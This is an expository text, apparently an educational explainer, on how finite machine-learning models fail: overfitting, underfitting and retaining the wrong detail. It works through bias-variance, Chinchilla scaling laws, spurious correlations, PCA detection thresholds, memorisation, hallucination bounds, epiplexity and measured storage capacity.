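# How finite models fail: fitting noise, missing structure and keeping the wrong detail

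## Noise, structure and the limits of a finite model

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and training sets them from examples. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and intercept, while Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion. Developers fit the parameters on *training data*, then measure the error on *test data*, examples not used in the fitting, because a model is meant to work on new cases. The measure of error is the *loss*. For a predicted number, it is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

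Training data contain both structure and noise. *Structure* is regularity that also holds for examples not yet seen, such as ice cream selling on warm days. *Noise* is variation that does not help to predict new examples, such as a customer happening to walk past at ten past three. The two are not labelled in the data, and fitting either one lowers the training loss. The model computes its output from internal quantities, its *representation* of the input, so later steps cannot use information that the representation drops.

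A model's *capacity*, meaning how much it can fit or store, is finite, and so is the supply of examples. A model can fail in three ways.

*Overfitting* means fitting a model to accidents of the training sample. Suppose a shop records the item, the buyer and the minute of every sale. A model that looks up the minute can reproduce all past sales, but it is useless for predicting next week's sales because those minutes won't recur. Overfitting is harmful when it raises the error on new examples, but it doesn't always do so.

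*Underfitting* is failing to capture structure that the data contain. A household with electric heating and air conditioning uses a lot of electricity in cold and hot weather, and little in between. A straight line fitted to consumption against temperature cannot fall and then rise, so it would miss this pattern even with ten more years of meter readings.

The third failure, keeping the wrong detail, has no settled name. It happens when a model's representation preserves what the training task rewarded and drops what a later task needs. For example, a student who may bring one index card into a history exam fills it with dates, but the questions are about causes. The dates are correct, so the student did not memorise noise, but they took up the space that causes needed. Shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not in the situation of use, are closely related.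 Keeping the wrong detail is the easiest of the three failures to overlook because training loss and test loss can both be low.

### Bias, variance and irreducible noise

For squared error, overfitting and underfitting have an exact accounting. Suppose each observation is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true function and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Training on a random sample produces a fitted function $\hat f$. Another sample would have produced another $\hat f$, so let $\bar f(x)$ be the average prediction at $x$ over all the samples that one might have drawn. The error on a fresh observation at $x$ then splits into three pieces:

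$$y - \hat f(x) = \varepsilon + \big(f(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)$$

Now square both sides and average over the fresh noise and over the draw of the training sample. Squaring gives three squares and three cross products, and all the cross products vanish. The fresh noise has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, which disposes of the two products that contain it. In the last one, $f(x) - \bar f(x)$ is a fixed number, while $\bar f(x) - \hat f(x)$ averages to zero by the definition of $\bar f$. What remains is

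$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]$$

The term $\sigma^2$ is the irreducible noise. The middle term is the squared *bias*, where bias is how far the method's predictions are off when averaged over training samples. The last term is the *variance*, which measures how much the fitted function changes from sample to sample. Underfitting from too rigid a model shows up as bias, and harmful overfitting shows up as variance. None of the terms can be negative, so the expected error can't be lower than $\sigma^2$.

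Distinguishing bias from variance matters because they have different remedies. More data reduces variance but leaves the bias of a rigid model roughly unchanged. More parameters usually reduce bias and raise variance, but the number of parameters is a crude measure of flexibility. The curve $a\sin(bx)$ has only two, yet it can pass as close as one likes to almost any set of points if it oscillates fast enough. In some settings, test error also falls again once the parameters far outnumber the examples, a pattern known as double descent.

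Noise is irreducible only relative to the inputs and computing power available. The noise variance is whatever the inputs leave unexplained, so a shop that adds the weather forecast to its inputs may turn some of its noise into structure. On computing power, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to pseudorandom number generators, short programs whose output is fully determined by a secret starting value, the seed. If the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, an observer without the seed and with a realistic amount of computation cannot predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, and adding a few more parameters doesn't help. The output is noise to that observer, though it is entirely structure to anyone who has the seed.

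### One regression with numbers

The trade-off between bias and variance is easiest to see in an example where we can compute both. Suppose a quantity depends on an infinite list of features. The features are *orthonormal*, meaning that each has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different features averages to zero, so no feature duplicates another's contribution. The true coefficient of feature $j$ is $1/j$, so the first feature matters much more than the tenth, and the fiftieth hardly matters. The noise variance is 1, and there are $n$ training examples.

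A model of size $k$ estimates the first $k$ coefficients and sets all the others to zero. Because the features do not overlap, leaving out feature $j$ costs exactly its squared coefficient, $1/j^2$. That is the bias. Each coefficient that the model does keep carries an estimation error of variance $1/n$, and there are $k$ of them. That is the variance. On top of the irreducible 1, the model pays

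$$\sum_{j>k}\frac{1}{j^2} + \frac{k}{n}$$

| Terms kept | Missed structure | Total, n = 100 | Total, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.314 | 0.284 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.195 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.520 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.010 | 0.020 |

With 100 examples, three terms are too few and fifty are far too many. Features 11 to 50 are real structure, and a model that includes them is closer to the truth in form. But it does worse than one that leaves them out, because 100 examples are too few to estimate their coefficients accurately. The fiftieth coefficient is 0.02 and the typical error in estimating it is 0.1, so the estimate is nearly all noise.

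Keeping term $j$ removes $1/j^2$ of bias and adds $1/n$ of variance, so the term is worth keeping as long as $j$ is below the square root of $n$. The best size is therefore about 10 terms for 100 examples and about 100 terms for 10,000.

Suppose someone chose ten terms when there were 100 examples, and the data then grew a hundredfold. The ten-term model's error falls from 0.195 to 0.096. Nearly all of the remaining error is missed structure, which more data will not remove. Increasing the model to 100 terms reduces the error to 0.020. The model size that suited the smaller dataset underfits the larger one, and adding parameters fixes this, unlike in the 100-example case.

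The table uses a standard formula, which Birgé (2006) derives in *The Brouwer Lecture 2005* for linear regression with normally distributed noise. The error is the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function that the model can express, plus the noise variance times the number of parameters. Dividing by $n$ gives the error per example. He finds an error of the same form for histograms, where the parameters are the bars. A histogram with too few bars blurs the distribution, while one with too many has each bar depending on only a handful of observations. An approximate model that leaves out real but weak influences can therefore beat the correct model, although Birgé also warns that a grossly wrong model can be terrible.

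The example makes the problem look easier than it is in two respects. The variance is $k/n$ only if errors in different coefficients do not interfere with one another. In an ordinary least-squares fit to 100 randomly drawn examples, the features are only roughly orthonormal within the sample, and the variance climbs faster than $k/n$ as $k$ approaches $n$. More seriously, the rule for the best size used the true coefficients, which nobody knows. Birgé calls a choice made with that knowledge an "oracle". Real methods have to approximate this choice from data alone, for instance by comparing sizes on held-out examples, and the approximation adds some error.

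### The same accounting for language models

Nobody can write down the true coefficients of English. What researchers can do is train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to the losses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and proposed

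$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that the fit determines. A formula of this kind, which predicts loss from scale, is a *scaling law*.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, attribute $E$ to the unpredictability of text, since the words so far rarely determine the next one, $A/N^{\alpha}$ to the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ to the limited amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues derive the same three terms with a decomposition much like the one for squared error. They start with the loss of a perfect predictor, add the gap between it and the best possible model with $N$ parameters, and then add the gap between that model and the one that training produces after a single pass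 over $D$ tokens. The first gap corresponds to bias, and the second is similar to variance but also includes error from incomplete optimisation.

The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published plot and refitted the formula. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded an exponent too coarsely. The refitted values are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

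With these one can take a real model apart. Gopher, DeepMind's predecessor to Chinchilla, had 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula puts its loss above the floor at 0.050 for limited size and 0.132 for limited data. Doubling the parameters would save about 0.011. Doubling the text would save about 0.030, nearly three times as much, and even an infinitely large Gopher could not gain more than 0.050 on the same text. Chinchilla used a similar amount of computation on a model a quarter of the size and more than four times the text. Its two terms are 0.081 and 0.075, close to balance, and the predicted loss is lower. In practice Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. (These are extrapolations, since the runs behind the formula were all much smaller, and the two models also differed in details such as the optimiser.)

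*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a model *capacity-limited* when it has too few parameters for its data. More text usually adds little, because the model cannot fully represent what the text has in common with earlier examples. A *data-limited* model, such as Gopher, has more parameters than its data can train. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $N$ times the number of tokens $D$, so under a fixed compute budget, adding parameters leaves fewer tokens for training, and the best size lies between the two extremes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this size by substituting the budget into the loss formula and setting the derivative to zero. The best $N$ grows as the budget to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With the corrected constants that power is 0.51, so parameters and tokens should grow in nearly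 equal proportion.

In the regression, extra terms eventually did damage because the variance $k/n$ rises with $k$. The scaling law's data term, however, does not contain $N$, so adding parameters while holding the text fixed always lowers the predicted loss, though by less and less. The formula can leave out harmful overfitting because it describes training in which, as Lovelace and colleagues stress, every token is new to the model. Repeating text carries a penalty that the formula omits.

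The floor $E$ is also somewhat uncertain, because nobody observes it. It is the value the fitted curve would approach with unlimited size and data, and the correction moved it from 1.69 to 1.82, a shift larger than Chinchilla's entire size term. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula's forecasts on runs that used more computation than those used for fitting, and the errors grew with the gap. The formula is a good guide to balancing size and data near measured scales, but a poor way to estimate how much of a language is noise.

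The scaling law does not cover the third failure, keeping the wrong detail. It predicts only the average loss on fresh text from the same source as the training text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) breaks this average down into the losses on individual tokens and examines whether the curve is smooth because models learn different tokens at different scales. If they do, a small drop in the average may come from a large improvement on a few tokens and none on the rest, and the curve does not show which tokens improved.

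A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful representation. Finzi and colleagues found that presenting the same data in a different order can worsen the training loss but improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. They argue that the harder order forces the model to develop more internal structure, some of which can be reused for other tasks. As a rough measure of how much structure a model has absorbed, they propose the area between the loss curve during training and its final level. On a file of random access keys, the loss has little room to fall, so the area is small. But they caution that this measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to a particular task. A model can therefore reach the loss predicted by the scaling law and still have kept the wrong detail for a given task.

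Someone with a disappointing model can work through the possible causes in order. They can first check whether the data make it possible to separate signal from noise, since no change to the model will help if they don't. They can then find out how much the model can store, whether its overfitting does any harm, and how large a model the data support. If the model still misses structure, they should look for the cause before adding parameters. Finally, they can examine what the representation kept, whether it relies on cues that will fail in use, and whether it suits a new task.

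## Can the data tell signal from noise?

A data set can contain structure without giving usable evidence of it. This can happen when someone has searched through too many candidate patterns, when the pattern is too faint for the number of samples, when it concerns cases that rarely occur, or when finding it would take more computation than anyone has. Each of these problems needs its own check, and a larger model helps with only some of them.

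### Chance patterns found by searching

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 measurements on each of 100 patients, along with a label for how well a treatment worked, and none of the measurements is related to the label. The sample correlation between each measurement and the label will still vary around zero, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Under a common test, a correlation counts as real if it is more than two standard errors from zero, which here means beyond ±0.2. An unrelated measurement passes this test by chance 4.55% of the time, so about 455 of the 10,000 pass.

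The best of the 10,000 measurements correlates with the label at about 0.4, because a normally distributed quantity falls at least 3.9 standard errors from its mean about once in 10,000 tries. Someone who saw only that measurement, and not the other 9,999, would reasonably take it for a discovery.

Combining measurements makes this worse. If we take the 20 strongest and flip the sign of those that correlate negatively, each correlates with the label at only about 0.33. But when we add them up, their errors partly cancel, and the sum correlates at about 0.8. The sum is still useless for predicting patient 101's label. A model with a parameter for every measurement does much the same thing without anyone choosing the 20, so adding parameters here only widens the search.

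If the test were repeated on 100 new patients, about 21 of the 455 measurements would pass again, roughly half of them with the opposite sign, and the previous best measurement would most likely fall within 0.1 of zero. This check works only if the new patients played no part in choosing the measurements. A frequent mistake is to pick the best measurements using all the patients and only then cross-validate, that is, fit the model on some patients and score it on the rest. The score stays high because the patients used for scoring have already influenced the choice of measurements. To avoid this, the selection has to be repeated within each split, using only the patients the model is fitted on.

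If there are no new patients, one can shuffle the labels. Randomly reassigning the labels breaks every link between measurements and outcome but leaves everything else in place. One then reruns the entire procedure, including the selection and any tuning, and records the best score. If the real run beats all of 99 shuffled runs, chance would produce that result about one time in 100. In the hospital example the shuffled runs would also find a best correlation of about 0.4, which shows what the original 0.4 was worth. (Where a patient contributes several records, the labels have to move patient by patient. Shuffling single records destroys dependence that the real data have, and the shuffled runs then understate what chance can do.)

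A real signal can get lost among useless measurements that correlate by chance. In 100 patients, a measurement with a true correlation of 0.3 sits about three standard errors from zero, but so many candidates are tested that about 27 of 10,000 useless ones do at least as well. With 400 patients the standard error is 0.05, so the real measurement sits six standard errors out, while the best useless one still reaches only about four. Extra examples help a lot because the best chance result grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises it only from about 3.9 standard errors to about 4.9.

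### Directions too faint to detect

A method can also search through candidates that nobody has listed. Suppose a machine has 1,000 sensors, and a hidden factor, such as wear in a bearing, slightly shifts the readings of many of them. Without labels, one can use *principal component analysis* (PCA), which looks for the weighted combination of sensors, or *direction*, along which the readings vary most, and hope that this direction reflects the wear. In effect, PCA searches through every direction in a 1,000-dimensional space.

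The standard setting for studying this is the *spiked covariance model*. The readings have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is $1 + s$. Write $c$ for the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for nonnull complex sample covariance matrices*, found that the extra variance $s$ leaves no trace in the largest sample variance until it passes a threshold. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, studied how well the estimated direction then matches the true one. A natural measure of the match is the squared overlap, meaning the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. When samples and dimensions are both numerous, it is

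$$\text{squared overlap} = \frac{1 - c/s^2}{1 + c/s} \quad \text{if } s > \sqrt{c}, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The threshold exists because noise alone produces directions with a large sample variance, up to about $(1+\sqrt{c})^2$. With 1,000 sensors and 250 samples, $c$ is 4 and the largest sample variance from pure noise is about 9, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A factor with $s = 1.5$ has a true variance of 2.5 and can't be distinguished from the noise directions. The table shows how this changes as the number of samples grows.

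| Samples | c | Largest variance from noise alone | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 444 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 0 (threshold) |
| 500 | 2 | 5.83 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.91 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.90 |

In the ten-term regression, each additional example improved the estimates a little. Here, detection begins near 444 samples, so someone could double the data from 200 samples to 400, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the sensors share no common factor. With finite data the change is less sharp than in the formula, but extra samples still appear to make no difference over a long range.

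One check is to compare the largest sample variance with $(1+\sqrt{c})^2$, the value expected from noise alone. The margin can be small. Above the threshold, the factor raises the largest sample variance to $(1+s)(1+c/s)$, which at 1,000 samples is 4.17, compared with 4.00 for noise. The formula also assumes that all sensors are equally noisy. It is usually safer to shuffle each sensor's readings separately and rerun PCA. Shuffling preserves each sensor's behaviour but destroys the relations between sensors. If the largest variance in the real data is not clearly higher than in the shuffled data, PCA has found no structure that can be distinguished from noise.

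Another check is to split the samples in half, run PCA on each half and compare the two directions. Agreement is good evidence for a direction, but disagreement is weak evidence against it, because halving the samples can hide a real direction near the threshold. With 1,000 samples, each half has 500, and its direction has a squared overlap of 0.05 with the true one. The squared overlap between the halves is then only about 0.002, hardly more than the 0.001 expected of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions. With 4,000 samples, the overlap between the halves would be 0.34.

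A more flexible model does not remove the threshold. If the noise is Gaussian and nothing is known in advance about the direction, no other method does reliably better. Prior knowledge does help. If the bearing can affect only ten known sensors, discarding the other 990 makes the search much smaller. Adding sensors can help or hurt. Another 1,000 that do not respond to the bearing would reduce the overlap at 1,000 samples from 0.33 to 0.05, while another 1,000 that respond as strongly as the first would double $s$ and raise the overlap to 0.47.

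### Cases seen only once

Suppose a set of labelled photographs contains only one picture of a three-wheeled car, correctly labelled "car", and only one of a rowing boat, mislabelled "car". Both labels disagree with what the rest of the data would suggest, and nothing in the training set shows which one is wrong.

Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that ignoring both can reduce accuracy. He treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations with very different frequencies, and asks how common a subpopulation is likely to be if it appeared exactly once among $n$ examples. If its frequency is $f$, the chance of exactly one appearance is about $nf e^{-nf}$. Suppose frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many subpopulations between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The density of frequencies is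 then proportional to $1/f$. Multiplying the two gives a distribution for $f$ proportional to $e^{-nf}$, which has mean $1/n$.

A case seen once in 50,000 examples should make up about one in 50,000 future cases. One such case is negligible, but if 5,000 of the 50,000 examples are one-offs, together they stand for about 10% of future cases. A method that does not fit them will get wrong whatever part of that 10% it cannot predict from the other examples. Fitting one-offs still helps when some are mislabelled. If one label in five is wrong, copying the label is right four times out of five, and nothing else in the data supports a better guess. Feldman proves more generally that the extra error is at least the number of one-off examples the method fails to fit, multiplied by the expected frequency of a case seen once.

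Whether to ignore an example unlike any other in the data depends largely on whether there is a long tail of rare subpopulations. If every real subpopulation were common enough to appear 20 times on average, almost none would appear just once, so a lone example would very probably be an error and ignoring it would be right.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in image classifiers. They defined an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network labels it correctly when it was in the training set, minus the probability when it was not. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken too much computation, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual examples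 and mislabelled ones, much like the car and the boat. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training image affected the classification of each test image. In two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the networks classified some test images correctly largely because of one memorised training image, often a very similar one, and removing the memorised images lowered test accuracy. Some of the benefit of memorisation may come from near-duplicate photographs in the training and test sets, so it could be smaller on independently collected images.

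Together, these two measurements can help separate rare cases from mistakes. A high memorisation score means only that an example is unlike the others. If fitting the example also improves predictions on held-out examples, it is probably a rare case worth keeping. If fitting it doesn't improve them, the example may be a mistake, or the held-out set may contain nothing similar, so someone has to check the label or find a second example like it. More parameters can help a model keep rare cases, since memorising them takes storage.

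### Facts with no pattern behind them

A model cannot memorise a fact that never appeared in its training text, and it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on the errors that such facts cause in a *base model*, a language model that has had only its initial training on text. The error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays.

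The errors fall on birthdays the model never saw, though it may have memorised the ones it saw once. The once-seen share matters because it estimates how often a new question will concern an unseen fact, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one training example at random, its fact will be missing from the remaining examples only if it appeared once, so the chance of this is exactly the once-seen share.

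A model could still avoid errors by declining to answer, but a base model is pushed to answer by *calibration*, the match between the probabilities it assigns and the frequencies in its training text. If a fifth of the birthday statements in new text would be unfamiliar, a calibrated model also puts about a fifth of its probability on unfamiliar statements. For those statements, it cannot tell which date belongs to which person, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

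Kalai and colleagues make this precise for facts whose right answers are random and independent of one another. For $N$ training examples, their bound holds with probability at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \text{once-seen share} \;-\; \frac{2}{m} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to its more confident answers and the share of real text that those answers make up. The third term allows for sampling error and can be large. With a million training examples it is 0.118, so a once-seen share of 20% guarantees a minimum error rate of just under 8%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. That minimum rises to 18% with 100 million examples, while with 10,000 there is no guarantee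 of any errors.

The proof turns generation into a yes-or-no problem. The model is used to classify a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and a statement is classified as true if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on this classification. For birthdays missing from the training text, no classifier can do much better than guessing, which is wrong half the time, so the error rate when generating them is at least close to one. Kalai and colleagues also show why $\delta$ should be small after initial training. If the model's confident answers had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by a single factor would reduce the training loss, so training that reaches a minimum has already made that adjustment.

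Calibration alone can't justify a much higher bound in general. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), describe a procedure that is calibrated but would be useless as a language model. It memorises the training facts, mixes in random unseen ones, and errs at close to the once-seen rate.

The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, each fact has only one wording, the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text and alternative wordings to make the problem worse. The result also assumes that no pattern connects the facts, which is more restrictive. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts and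 systematic facts, whose truth follows from underlying rules. A model that has learned to multiply can answer a multiplication that appears once in the training text, or never, so counting items seen once is informative only where there is no such rule.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version of the bound is uninformative once the training text grows beyond a limit roughly proportional to the number of unseen statements. That version also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, or at least that each probability is within a fixed factor of the average. *Innovation* derives further lower bounds to complement it. In the 2025 version, by contrast, the sampling term shrinks as $N$ grows, though the once-seen share may also shrink if the added text repeats known facts.

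Miao and Kearns tested the earlier relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). In their simulations, models trained on more once-seen facts generally made more errors, as the relationship predicts. But when they treated the bound as an equation and estimated its coefficients, these varied a good deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They also reduced errors by deliberately miscalibrating models to give more probability to well-learned facts. The share of once-seen facts is therefore a useful warning of errors, but a poor predictor of a particular model's error rate.

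OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls it a misconception that these errors are inevitable in a finished product, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is not calibrated in their sense. However, most tests give no credit for abstaining, so they reward guessing.

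The bound also leaves some errors unexplained. It doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. References to books and articles should also appear many times, since authors, publishers and libraries all repeat them, yet language models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the cause may be how the model represents such facts, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

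Someone whose model invents facts can start by counting how often those facts appear in the training text. If they mostly appear once or never, a larger model trained on the same text can't learn the missing ones, and the remedy is to supply the records or let the model abstain. If the facts appear many times and the model still gets them wrong, the text contained the evidence, and a larger or better-designed model might help.

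### Structure that takes too much computation to find

The output of the pseudorandom generators mentioned earlier is the extreme case of structure that looks like noise to a learner with limited computation. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output contains only 256 bits of information for an observer who could try every seed, but roughly a million for any feasible learner.

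Finzi and colleagues separate what such a learner can find from what it can't by asking for the shortest way to send the data to somebody else. The sender first transmits a program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible data, and then the data themselves in a code based on those probabilities. A better program makes the second part shorter, but the program costs bits too. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, let $P^*$ be the one with the smallest expected total:

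$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

The length of the program, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that budget can extract. The expected length of the second part, $\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that stays unpredictable within the budget. A million coin flips have a million bits of time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than the short one that gives each outcome a probability of one half. A strictly alternating string of zeros and ones has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data has time-bounded entropy of nearly the full length of the output and nearly constant epiplexity, assuming that the generator is secure and the learner's running time grows only polynomially.

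Cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off, illustrate the difference. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours, so the rule is a table with eight entries. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule. The models learned rule 15 almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30, while their loss on rule 54 kept falling slowly as training went on. Rule 54 therefore has high epiplexity and rule 30 almost none, although the programs that generate them are equally short.

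The failure on rule 30 depends on how much computation separates the two rows. In a separate experiment with only eight steps, a model predicted the later row from the earlier one as well as possible. On the same pairs of rows, it fell short of the best possible prediction when it had to recover the earlier row from the later one.

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. The area under the loss curve, introduced earlier as a rough measure, comes from a coding argument. Suppose the sender encodes each batch of data with the model as it stands and then trains on that batch. A receiver who decodes the batch and trains in the same way ends up with the same model. The total message is the sum of the losses along the way. Encoding the same batches with the finished model would have taken fewer bits, and the difference is an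 estimate of what went into the model:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i}\big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)\big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$th batch and $P_i$ is the model just before training on it. If the loss starts 4 bits per token above its final level and falls in a straight line over 10 million tokens, the area is 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. The losses must come from batches that the model has not yet trained on. Otherwise the curve also falls because the model is memorising, and the area counts memorised noise as structure.

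The loss-curve estimate is not rigorous. Both code lengths are only upper limits on the shortest possible ones, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit, and the argument does not guarantee a program that runs within the time allowed. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a second model, the student, learns from text sampled from saved versions of the first, the teacher. Each step adds roughly the number of bits by which teacher and student disagree, and the result is an actual code with a known running time. This method takes two to ten times as long to compute. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two tend to rank data sets similarly, so the loss-curve estimate is reasonable for comparisons but doubtful as an absolute number.

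Either estimate can miss structure if the training run is too small. For example, when Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, putting the final board position before the moves gave both higher entropy and higher epiplexity than putting it after. The difference vanished when they used little computation, probably because models in small runs learn only surface statistics that both formats share. A low estimate from a small run is therefore weak evidence that a data set contains little structure to learn.

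A high estimate does not guarantee useful structure. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026), a theoretical paper on markets, makes the measure depend on how the data is represented and what is being predicted, as well as on the computing budget. White noise and a trivial calendar rule both score low on it. Telling them apart requires checking the final loss too, because the loss stays high for noise but drops quickly for the calendar rule.

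A loss curve can stay flat for different reasons. The data may be noise, they may contain structure that no feasible learner can find, or they may follow a learnable rule that the training method fails to find, as can happen with parity functions. It is worth repeating the run with several times the computation. If the loss begins to fall, a larger model may help. If it does not, changing the training data is often more informative. Adding the intermediate rows of rule 30, for example, turns a prediction across 48 steps into 48 separate lookups in an eight-entry table. If the loss then drops, the original data contained structure.

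## Measuring how much a model can store

Rare cases and one-off facts take up storage, so a model can fail on them because it has run out of room. A parameter occupies 16 or 32 bits of computer memory, but a trained model may use only a few of those bits. To find out how many, researchers have to fill a model to capacity and measure how much it has stored.

### Filling a model with random strings

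Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on noise: strings of 64 tokens, each drawn independently at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since $2^{11} = 2048$, each token carries 11 bits and each 64-token string carries 704 bits. No token helps to predict another, so a model can lower its training loss only by memorising the strings.

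To count the memorised bits, they used code lengths, as in the estimates of epiplexity: a string to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $\log_2 1/p$ bits. Without a model, every string takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives one of its training strings a probability of $2^{-100}$, the string takes 100 bits, and the model holds the other 604. (It would still almost never produce the whole string when generating text, so stored bits are not the same as verbatim recall.) For $N$ strings the total is

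$$\text{stored bits} = 704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{p(x_i)}$$

The measurement then runs as follows:

1. Train a new model on a small set of random strings and compute the stored bits.
2. Repeat with larger and larger sets until the total stops rising.
3. Take the highest total as the capacity of a model of that size.
4. Do the same for other model sizes, and divide each capacity by the number of parameters.

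The ceiling is easy to see in a check on a model with about 670,000 parameters, where the number of strings stayed at 4,096 and the strings got longer.

| Tokens per string | Bits in the data | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180,000 | 173,000 |
| 16 | 721,000 | 715,000 |
| 32 | 1.44 million | 1.44 million |
| 64 | 2.88 million | 2.29 million |
| 128 | 5.77 million | 2.36 million |
| 256 | 11.5 million | 2.44 million |

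When strings are up to 32 tokens long, the model stores nearly everything. From 64 tokens on, the data exceed its capacity, and quadrupling the data adds only about 6% to the stored total. Part of that 6% comes from the few extra parameters the model needs to handle longer strings.

The main experiment used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one to eight layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each model trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings. Capacity grew almost in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With 16-bit parameters, the average over sixteen model shapes was 3.51 bits, though individual shapes ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. With 32-bit parameters, the average was 3.83. Doubling the size of each parameter in memory raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits held no training data.

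These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter values that would store the most. The shortfall is worse with very large data sets. In a million training steps, each string in a set of 8 million appears only about 256 times, and a model stored little more than half as much on that set as on smaller ones. The procedure therefore takes the highest total instead of the total on the largest set.

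The study covers models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the largest ones were used for a different test, *membership inference*, which is guessing from the loss whether a passage was in the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve on small models that predicts how well this guessing works from the ratio of capacity to data. They then chose data sets for which the curve predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on models of 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, where 0.5 is chance. The larger model scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, and the smaller one 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98. These results are fair evidence that capacity keeps growing in proportion to parameters, but not that the value is 3.6, because the curve's fitted constants would compensate for any other value.

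### Why other measurements give lower figures
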